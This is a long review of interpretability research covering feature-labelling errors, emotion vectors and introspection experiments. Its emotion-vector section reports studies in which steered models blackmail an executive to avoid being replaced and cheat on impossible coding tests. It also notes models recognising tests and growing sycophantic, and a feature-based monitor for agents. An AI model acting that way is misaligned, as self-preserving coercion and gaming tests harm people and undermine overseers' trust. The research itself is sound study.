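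Other labels did not describe what activated their features. A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A "Morocco" feature responded to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, supposedly about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and suppressing it removed the word "exposure" from a passage about cameras. In these three cases the steering results match the activations, so the features are consistent but mislabelled.

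A few features were active almost everywhere. One with a label about climate change responded to more than 96% of all tokens, a far more extreme case than the invented coffee feature. Some others had labels that mentioned money or weight loss but responded much more strongly to the marker that opens every text than to any word in it. Steering two of these still produced text about money or weight loss, though somewhat erratically.

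The labels also described the differences between similar features poorly. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should fit its label better than the other four labels, such as "Pinot Noir" for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". In three of the five groups of terms, a feature with a different label responded more strongly than the intended one. The feature for wine and coffee did not respond to the word "coffee" on its own, but it responded after "cup of", even in "cup of poison".

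Steering with a feature sometimes failed to produce the expected concept, even when nothing in the feature's activations suggested a problem. Amplifying a tennis feature by a coefficient of 1 changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a coefficient of 2 produced tennis. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, which remained the answer at every higher strength tested. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, but hot tea at 6.

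The label errors are better established than the steering failures. Anyone can repeat the coffin test by comparing two words that share four letters. The steering examples show only one continuation for each setting, with a fixed random seed, and a model that gives several sports similar probabilities might switch from baseball to soccer after any small disturbance. A comparison with random vectors of the same strength would help to show whether that happened here. Ronge and colleagues do establish that a reader can't tell a good label from a bad one by its wording, but nobody can derive an error rate from their study because they chose their examples and say they lacked the resources for a representative sample.

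They recommend paying less attention to what a feature represents and more to how changing it affects the output. They compare this with medicine, where regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects in patients even if nobody fully understands how it works. This is sensible for controlling a model. But drug trials test a treatment on the kind of patient who will receive it, and a steering test would have to use the kinds of prompts the model will receive, which are much harder to list than kinds of patients.

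### Whether people recognise the names

A language model can write a fluent name for a pattern that no person would recognise. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tested for this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), using names for clusters of text tags rather than for autoencoder features. The company used a language model to tag millions of passages, grouped nearly 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded the incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. A language model named each cluster. The company then trained its own model, Steerling-8B, to use the resulting 33,732 concepts when making predictions.

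The people in the study saw neither the tags nor the passages. For each concept they saw a list of words that are unusually common in its passages, ranked by

lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

In the first phase, nine people looked at lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each list they saw, and rated whether its words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a clear yes (4 or 5 out of 5) and judged 17% incoherent. In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

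| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another person in the study | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

Raters gave low ratings to names from other concepts, which shows that they were not simply approving anything plausible. In paired comparisons, the language model's name was preferred to a human one 62% of the time. This is decent evidence that language models can name a word list as well as people, though it comes from the model's developer and covers only 34 of more than 33,000 concepts. The clusters were also favourable material because they were made of descriptions in ordinary language, whereas an autoencoder feature is a direction that may match no description.

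The test can't detect the error in the invented coffee example. If we count passages instead of words, "coffee" appears in 20% of the passages that activate the feature and 5% of all passages, which gives a lift of 4. The highest possible lift is 5, for a word found only in passages that activate the feature. "Coffee" would therefore be near the top of the list, and a rater would rightly say that the name fits the list, although it doesn't fit four-fifths of the passages that activate the feature.

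Madsen and colleagues also had a language model rate how relevant the names were to individual passages, on a five-point scale. Concepts from a passage's own tags scored 3.50 on average, while concepts that a trained classifier assigned to new passages averaged 2.94. Most assignments were at least loosely relevant, but a name that suited a cluster was less reliable as a description of any one passage that received it.

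### Readable labels from a random network

Even an accurate label may describe something that the model never learned. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on research language models from the Pythia family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of these models with random weights. The first version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weights, the second kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and the third was the model before training. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the labels.

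In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, so that two occurrences of "coffee" had unrelated vectors. The scores then fell to around chance, so the random networks did not match the trained ones merely because the test accepts anything.

The control suggests how a random network can have features with good labels. The network still starts from the same vector whenever "coffee" appears, and its random layers may preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find it. The label "the word coffee" would then be correct and score well, but it would describe the input rather than anything the network had learned to do. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial datasets that random networks can preserve sparse structure in their input, and may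 even add to it, but they do not determine which effect explains their result.

They did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. A label that covers many different words with a common meaning is therefore better evidence of learning than a label for a single word, even if the two have the same score.

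Other results limit how far the finding extends. Anthropic reported in 2023 that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random networks among their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Earlier work on chess-playing transformers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score can't show that autoencoders succeed on trained models, though they don't conclude that autoencoders fail on them. They recommend that researchers routinely run a random network for comparison.

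### Different features from a different seed

Labeling a feature also assumes that there is a feature to name. The random seed determines an autoencoder's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and checked whether they got the same features. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two features' encoder vectors pointed in similar directions and their decoder vectors did too (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each).

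Two autoencoders trained on a feed-forward block in Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. Two trained on a block in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had labels that scored well. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection, against an average of 0.72. Its nearest counterpart in the second autoencoder was only faintly similar and had a vague label about characters inside longer words. A good score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature, although features shared by more runs had higher scores on average.

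Instability also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had more features in common than those with TopK, and earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% in common. Larger autoencoders had a smaller share of their features in common. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

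Gerasimov and colleagues answered with a much larger experiment, training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42%, because the models and autoencoder sizes differed and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder vectors to match. The average also combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

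Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable features being active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of labels for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% of labels for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

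The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. Two autoencoders may divide that region along different axes. Joshi and colleagues made a similar point about internal coordinates that fit equally well after remixing. If this is right, an unstable feature's label names one arbitrary line through a real region, and the region would be the better thing to study. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders mainly from features that many runs had found, and these autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

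Repeating the training can show whether a feature recurs, but it doesn't test whether the feature's label is correct. A feature that responds to "coff" could appear in all 96 runs and receive the label "references to coffee" every time.

### Searching, guessing and proving

Some researchers already use labels with these limits in mind. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) built a monitor for AI agents, systems that use a language model to act through external tools. Before each step, the monitor uses the model's autoencoder features to predict whether the agent needs a tool and how risky its next action is. They describe their labels as "brief interpretability anchors" and use the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, only as a cross-check.

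The monitor's predictions don't depend on the labels, because its classifiers use only the features' activations. One feature that helps to predict risk is labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", and the warning would be the same under any other name. But the labels matter for auditing. Tatsat and Shater use an autoencoder because named features help people to audit a warning and trace its cause, and they accept some loss of accuracy in return. Classifiers that read the raw activations did better on held-out data, at 81.8% against 75.3% for predicting the need for a tool in one model. An auditor who relies on a wrong name would be worse off than one with no name, so the features behind an important warning need checking even if the rest do not.

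Searching tolerates more error than any other use of the labels. In the invented example, reading the 200 passages that activate the feature would turn up 40 of the 50 about coffee, whereas 200 random passages would contain about 10. Reading the most strongly activating passages first would be quicker still. Someone who searches a million labels for "coffee" can likewise discard each false hit after a few minutes. But such a search can't show that something is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. An empty search for "lying" could mean that the feature has a misleading label, or that an autoencoder trained with another seed would have found it.

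The automatic labels resemble the instinct lists in length and overlap, but they work better as hypotheses. Each label belongs to a fixed direction whose activation anyone can calculate, so a test can show that the label is wrong. Someone could test the label "references to coffee" on "coffin", "espresso" and "cup of poison", and two of those inputs would have exposed errors in the labels that Ronge and colleagues examined.

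A label with a good score is evidence only that the activations in the test correlated with a certain property of the text. A researcher who claims that the feature describes what the model has learned also needs passages from the whole range of activation, a random network for comparison and a second seed. A researcher who claims that the model uses the feature as its label suggests must also change the feature and compare the result with changes of the same size in random directions. Nobody can do all this for a million features, but a published argument usually depends on only a handful.

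## Emotion vectors: a causal effect under a psychological name

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and built a vector for each in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, where they work. The labels therefore came before the vectors, whereas autoencoder features are labeled after training. In tests, steering with some of the vectors greatly changed how often the model blackmailed someone or cheated. The argument since then has been about whether such effects justify the word "emotion".

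### From stories to vectors

The team asked Claude to write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. It wrote 1,200 stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics, and about 205,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations and dialogue. In one story for "desperate", a man takes his belongings to a pawn shop after his rent cheque bounces.

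Sofroniew and colleagues ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards. For an emotion e, they then computed

v_e = average for stories about e − average across all emotions

Some of the variation in these vectors had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce it, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions in which these varied, enough to account for half the variance. If u_k are those directions, each of length 1, the final vector is

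v_e − Σ_k (v_e · u_k) u_k

Most of the results use vectors from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

### Words and situations

The ban on emotion words does not rule out vectors that merely pick up vocabulary, because a story can avoid the word "afraid" and still mention trembling hands and racing hearts. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested the same procedure on 12 emotions using static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a story was enough to assign 41–51% of stories to the right emotion, compared with 11.2% for always choosing the most common one.

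A different test gives better evidence that the vectors track situations. The team wrote messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and changed only the dose. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the same study, reports that the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose grew dangerous, and the "calm" vector less so. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for more. The "terrified" vector's activity did not clearly differ between the two doses in early layers, but in later layers it was much higher for the larger dose. The user sounds cheerful in both messages and only one digit differs, so averaged word vectors would barely distinguish them.

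The arrangement of the vectors is weaker evidence. Their main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions (psychologists call this valence) and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of 45 emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might give a similar result.

### Steering preferences

To measure Claude's preferences, the team listed 64 activities, from being "trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked it to choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

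The team then steered the model while it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, a gain of 212 points means an activity would win about 77% of its comparisons with one that previously had the same rating. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with the original ratings predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85).

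These experiments used a strength of 0.5, or half the average length of the residual stream vector. At that strength, Claude may not have understood what it was choosing. When the team asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, a "blissful" strength of 0.3 made it call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. Some ratings may therefore have risen because Claude mistook the activity for a nicer one, rather than because a good mood made the actual activity more attractive.

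Valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, also accounts for much of the pattern. A language model's valence ratings correlated at 0.76 with how strongly each emotion's vector was associated with preference. For this experiment, the labels "pleasant" and "unpleasant" would have been nearly as informative as the names of individual emotions.

### Blackmail and cheating

The specific emotion names matter more in the tests of misbehaviour. In one test, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that a new system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version was too likely to recognise the scenario as a test and never blackmailed Kyle.

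A second test set coding tasks that no honest solution could complete. In one of them, Claude had to sum a list of numbers faster than Python can. It could admit that this was impossible, or write code that exploited a regularity in the test lists and would fail on many others. The team steered at a strength of 0.05, a tenth of the strength in the preference experiments:

| Steering | Blackmail in one scenario | Cheating on the summing task |
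|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Subtract "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Add "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Subtract "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% when the steering strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to +0.1. The same change with the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

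The team also tried other emotion vectors in the blackmail test. Adding "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate of blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to cause it. Adding "angry" raised the rate at first, but it fell again above a strength of 0.025. The transcripts show that it fell because the behaviour got worse. A very angry Alex told the whole company about the affair and so had nothing left to threaten Kyle with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result.

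Vectors of equal strength changed the blackmail rate in opposite directions, which general damage to the model would not explain. Random vectors would have been a useful further control, because all the emotion vectors come from the same kind of story. The vectors also have effects that their names don't suggest. The "calm" vector prevented blackmail, but it also made Claude more sycophantic in another test, as did "happy" and "loving".

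### What "functional emotions" claims

Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as "patterns of expression and behavior modeled after humans under the influence of an emotion", mediated by representations of emotion concepts. The definition has a behavioural part (the model acts somewhat as an emotional person would) and a causal part (its representations of emotion concepts contribute to that behaviour).

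They do not claim that Claude feels anything, or that its mechanisms resemble those of a human brain. They also don't claim that emotions have a special status inside the model, since the same method could produce vectors for hunger or soreness. They expect many other representations to contribute to blackmail and cheating.

The team also doesn't claim that Claude has a lasting mood. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point. When Claude writes about a sad character, the "sad" vector reflects the character's sadness, and it may reflect Claude's own role again once the story ends. Vectors built from conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2" were very similar to those from conversations between a human and an assistant, so the team found nothing specific to the assistant's own emotions.

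The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in speakers who expressed them, hid them or talked about something else. On new examples of the same kinds, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83%, well above the 7% expected by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of its training data, and did not call it a detector of lasting emotion.

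The team also built vectors from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and displayed another, so "hidden anger" would have been a natural label. These vectors were active on phrases such as "I am not angry", and steering with the one for sadness made a grieving character say "I'm fine." A vector for anger inside the model should have had some effect on blackmail at high strengths, but these had little. When that prediction failed, the researchers dropped the first name and called them "emotion deflection" vectors.

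### The missing mechanism

To explain "desperation" as a mechanism, researchers would first have to find the components that compute the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues found that early layers respond to the emotional tone of individual words, while later layers reflect context, such as a "not" before the emotion word. This shows roughly where the computation happens, but not which attention heads or feed-forward blocks perform it.

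The components that read the vectors are also unknown. In the preference experiment, the correlations were similar at every depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. The team suggests that attention heads there may attend to an option because of the pleasant emotions active on it. Nobody has tested this guess by removing those heads, and it covers only preferences. The word "mediate" in the definition of functional emotions is therefore a filler term for all the steps between the vector and the behaviour.

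It is also unclear whether one mechanism serves every case of "desperation". The vector was active when Claude read an email in which Kyle begged a colleague to keep his secret, when Alex had seven minutes left before the shutdown, and when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens of its budget in a coding session. The vector could feed into different computations in each case. It might help predict what Kyle will write in the first case and help choose what Alex does in the second.

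Similar scores may come from different processes. In the transcripts, Claude cheated with outbursts in capital letters when the team subtracted "calm". When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often on the summing task, but its reasoning read as composed.

Even the name of a single emotion can refer to more than one vector. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion, and the two were nearly at right angles. Steering with the current speaker's "afraid" vector made Claude write as though it were frightened, whereas steering with the other speaker's made it offer reassurance. The vectors built from stories mostly matched those for the current speaker, but the match was much weaker for "calm" and "loving". The results for "calm" in the table may therefore be specific to the vector built from stories.

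### Desperation or direction 14

Anthropic defends psychological vocabulary by saying that "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with demonstrated effects. A neutral label such as "direction 14" would refer to the same pattern, but the psychological name suggests what to test. The team expected "desperate" to be more active and "calm" less active when Claude used blackmail, and found roughly this across six versions of the scenario with 50 runs each. With only the neutral label, nobody would have had a reason to test the pattern on blackmail or look for an opposing one.

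Other results fit the names only in hindsight. Subtracting the "nervous" vector increased blackmail, which the team interpreted as a loss of inhibition. If blackmail had fallen, they could have said that a less nervous assistant has less reason to protect itself. The early lists of instincts had the same problem. A prediction supports a name only if it is made before the experiment.

A familiar name can also make a cause seem established when it isn't. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust describes the session in which Claude was running low on tokens, and concludes that the "desperate" pattern prompted it to work more efficiently. But Sofroniew and colleagues reported only that the vector was active in that session as Claude considered its budget. They ran their steering experiments, which test for causal effects, on other tasks.

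Rust defends a functional definition of emotion by comparing it with memory. A laptop has memory in the sense that it can store information and use it later, even though it has no experience of remembering. She still thinks another word would probably be better than "emotion", but admits that good alternatives are hard to find. The comparison is imperfect because engineers agree on what a computer's memory has to do, while psychologists, as Rust acknowledges, disagree about what emotions are for.

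Critics can also object that the word "emotion" implies properties that nobody tested. Human emotions involve changes in heart rate, hormones and facial expression, and some theorists hold that an emotion fundamentally results from bodily states. If they are right, no steering experiment could show that a model without a body has emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave open whether models can feel. They use the adjective "functional" to exclude both body and feeling from the term's meaning, but a reader who sees only "Claude's desperation" may assume both anyway.

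### Representing an emotion or having one

The vectors might represent emotions without playing an emotion's role in the model, just as a novelist can describe panic while calm. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) takes this view, treating the evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, agree, though they don't think that lacking a body or feelings settles the matter. The two psychologists hold that an emotion must both interpret a situation in context and reorganise how the whole system processes information.

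They give Claude partial credit on interpretation. They object that studies of the human brain find no consistent pattern for each emotion, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like a learned meaning than an emotional process. This objection is weak because brain studies compare different people as well as different occasions, whereas the vectors come from a single network. A fixed direction can also respond flexibly, as the "terrified" vector did when only the dose changed.

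The gap is larger for Goldenberg and Gross's second requirement. Fear in humans narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a while. They say that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. But where attention heads attend depends on the residual stream, so steering with "afraid" could in principle concentrate attention on signs of danger. Researchers could measure whether it does, and until then the question is open.

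*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) tests whether it matters whose emotion the model represents. The study steered three models towards pleasant or unpleasant valence while they read about visits to different zones, then measured which zone they chose. In one version, the visitor was either the model or a character called Maya. Steering during Maya's visits shifted the model's choice about as much as steering during its own, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99.

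This suggests that the model used valence as information about the zone, much as a person might choose a restaurant because a friend enjoyed it. When both the model and Maya visited each zone, the model's own visits counted somewhat more. But in one of the models, even random directions had more effect on the model's own visits, so the difference may reflect a general tendency to give those visits more weight.

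Sofroniew and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question either, because the researchers steered the model throughout the blackmail test. The steering itself kept "desperate" raised from one token to the next, a persistence they had failed to find in the unsteered model.

A more informative experiment would begin without steering. In one run, Claude would fail repeatedly at an impossible task. In another, it would read a stranger's desperate email, chosen to activate the "desperate" vector to the same degree. Both runs would then continue with the same unrelated task, on which Claude could cheat. If Claude cheated more only after its own failures, and removing the vector eliminated the difference, the vector would be functioning somewhat like Claude's own desperation. If the stranger's email increased cheating as much, a general representation of desperation would be enough to explain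 the result.

The test should measure whether the behaviour changes, not whether the vector stays active between the two tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a transformer can retrieve information from earlier tokens as needed, so an emotional state in Claude might have lasting effects without being continuously active.

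## "Introspective awareness": from a behavioural finding to a partial circuit

In the emotion experiments, researchers changed a model's internal state and watched what it did. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the internal state of Claude models and asked whether they had noticed. Some models sometimes said yes and correctly named the change, an ability he called "introspective awareness". These results first appeared in October 2025, and by March 2026 a team that included Lindsey had traced part of the mechanism. Researchers can therefore check this name against a partial circuit, which nobody can yet do for "desperation".

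### Injecting "bread"

Lindsey's method, concept injection, steers a model and asks it about the steering. To make a vector for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its residual stream just before the reply, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network and that some trials would contain one. He asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. In the trials with an injection, he added the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply. The text is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't get the answer from the text.

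A model may answer the second half of the question correctly without having noticed anything, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. The first half is harder, because nothing about bread obviously favours the word "yes". Lindsey therefore counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept.

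With 50 words and the best choice of layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one of the odd failures, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied that there was an injected thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey set out four criteria in advance for calling a model introspectively aware. The model's description of its internal state must be accurate. The description must also depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description (he calls this grounding). That influence must stay inside the network, because otherwise the model could infer a change by reading its own earlier output (internality). Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not merely turn the state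 into words (metacognitive representation). For example, if a researcher stimulates neurons that make a model say "love", it may answer "I am thinking about love" without having recognised anything about itself before the last word.

Concept injection tests the first three criteria fairly directly. Lindsey acknowledged that he had not directly demonstrated the fourth, but argued that an urge to say "bread" can't lead a model to answer "yes" unless the model registers something about its state, even if only that the state is unusual. He also warned that the mechanisms "could still be rather shallow and narrowly specialized", and that models may invent details, such as that the thought feels intrusive.

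When Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often. This counts against the simplest rival explanation, that injections make a model more likely to say yes to anything. A model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so gives it a reason to mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey tested this by inviting the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

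From the beginning, the name covered more than this one ability. In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected "bread" into its activations before that reply, Claude was more likely to say the word was intentional. This effect was strongest at a layer just past the middle of the model, whereas Claude detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concluded that the two abilities probably relied on different mechanisms.

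### "Apple" and other wrong guesses

Lindsey's score required a model both to detect a thought and to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, scored the two separately in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Neither model reported a thought when there was none. Qwen detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer, but correctly identified no more than 13.9% at any layer. The highest figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. These percentages are shares of coherent replies only, so they are not directly comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

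When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

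Three further experiments separated detection from identification. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald made the model output the injected word before the question, which raised correct identification more than detection at every layer. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected the injection almost as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less for injections in middle or late layers. In the third, they measured how many words into Qwen's reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, and correct ones after an average of 15 to 43, depending on the layer. This suggests that the model often detects early that something was injected, and that continued steering later pushes it towards the right word.

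The paper compares this with the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice something about their own processing and then invent an explanation for it. The answers follow a similar pattern, but that is only weak evidence that the mechanisms are alike.

Their controls also show that injection can bias a model towards saying yes, which could easily mislead an experimenter. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers and strengths, in 29% of trials it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still said yes more often to the real question than to any of these, so the bias doesn't explain the whole effect.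 In smaller models, it may. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) injected concepts into small models while asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Stronger injections increased the bias towards yes but not the models' sensitivity to the injection, though they allow that much larger models may differ.

### How training produces the ability

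In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for what causes Gemma3-27B, an open model with 62 layers, to answer "yes". They injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37. The finished model, which was further trained to act as an assistant, detected about 39% of the injections and gave no false positives.

The base model, trained only to predict text, produced claims of detecting a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and, at all but the highest injection strength, in 39.5–41.7% of trials with one. Its answers were therefore unrelated to the injection at these strengths. Without control trials, a researcher could have reported a slightly higher detection rate for the base model than for the finished model.

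To find out when the ability appears, the team turned to OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. After the base stage, OLMo learns to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). It then learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other, to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. The method for this stage is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points, for versions of OLMo that the team trained or downloaded:

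| Training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| Published version after imitation | −11.5 |
| Further imitation of only the better replies | −13.5 |
| Published version after DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preference data | +0.6 |
| DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |

A negative figure means that the model claimed to detect a thought more often when there was none than when there was one. Training on the better replies alone did not produce the ability, so the comparison between better and worse replies seems to matter. The subject of the replies mattered much less, since each category of data was enough on its own to produce some discrimination, and the team could leave out any one category without losing it. The team did not find out why this kind of training has this effect.

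Training also appears to hide some of the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations most closely linked to refusing requests. At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Assistants learn to deny having thoughts, and this denial may override a signal that is already present. Similarly, Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where their models answered "no", the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the later layers reversed this.

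The team also trained a single vector to make Gemma answer the question correctly, and added it to the model on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives. They interpret this as the vector bringing out an ability Gemma already had. However, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which extends concept injection to models that process images, notes that trained reports may rely on signals merely correlated with the state they describe.

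### Testing a single direction

Some concepts were much easier for Gemma to detect than others, which suggests a dull explanation. Perhaps the network has a direction that favours "yes", and the detectable concepts happen to point along it. The team divided the 500 concepts into 242 successes, which Gemma detected at least 32% of the time, and 258 failures. They took the difference between the two groups' average vectors, scaled it to length 1 to get a direction d, and split each concept vector v into two parts:

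v = (v · d) d + remainder

They then swapped one part of each vector at a time with the same part of a vector from the other group. Swapping the component along d lowered detection of the successes from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder lowered it to 44.4%. The same swaps raised detection of the failures from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively. If only the component along d mattered, a success given a failure's component should have become a failure, and swapping the remainder should have changed nothing.

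The swap test shows that d alone is not enough, but the model could still be using another single direction that lies partly along d and partly in the remainder. A second test checks for this with pairs of exactly opposite vectors, such as "bread" minus "justice" and "justice" minus "bread". If one vector pushes the model towards "yes" along a given direction, the other must push it away. For pairs of successful concepts, both vectors triggered detection 23.3% of the time, compared with 3.2% for pairs of failures. No single direction can produce that result, nor can a weighted sum of several, which is itself a single direction. The model must respond in some way to the size of a disturbance as well as its direction.

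### Evidence carriers and gates

To find the components responsible, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing attention layers had little effect. Replacing the feed-forward block in layer 45 lowered detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any block. They also copied block outputs from runs with an injection into runs without one, and only the output of this same block made the model significantly more likely to report a thought.

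They examined these blocks with transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses its features to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. For each feature, the team calculated how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no":

score = activation × (feature's output direction · (direction for "yes" − direction for "no"))

The candidate "gate" features were the 200 with the most negative scores, which did most to favour "no". Many of them were most active when there was no injection and became less active as the injection grew stronger in either direction, so a graph of their activation against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. "No" is therefore the default answer, and an injection weakens the features that support it.

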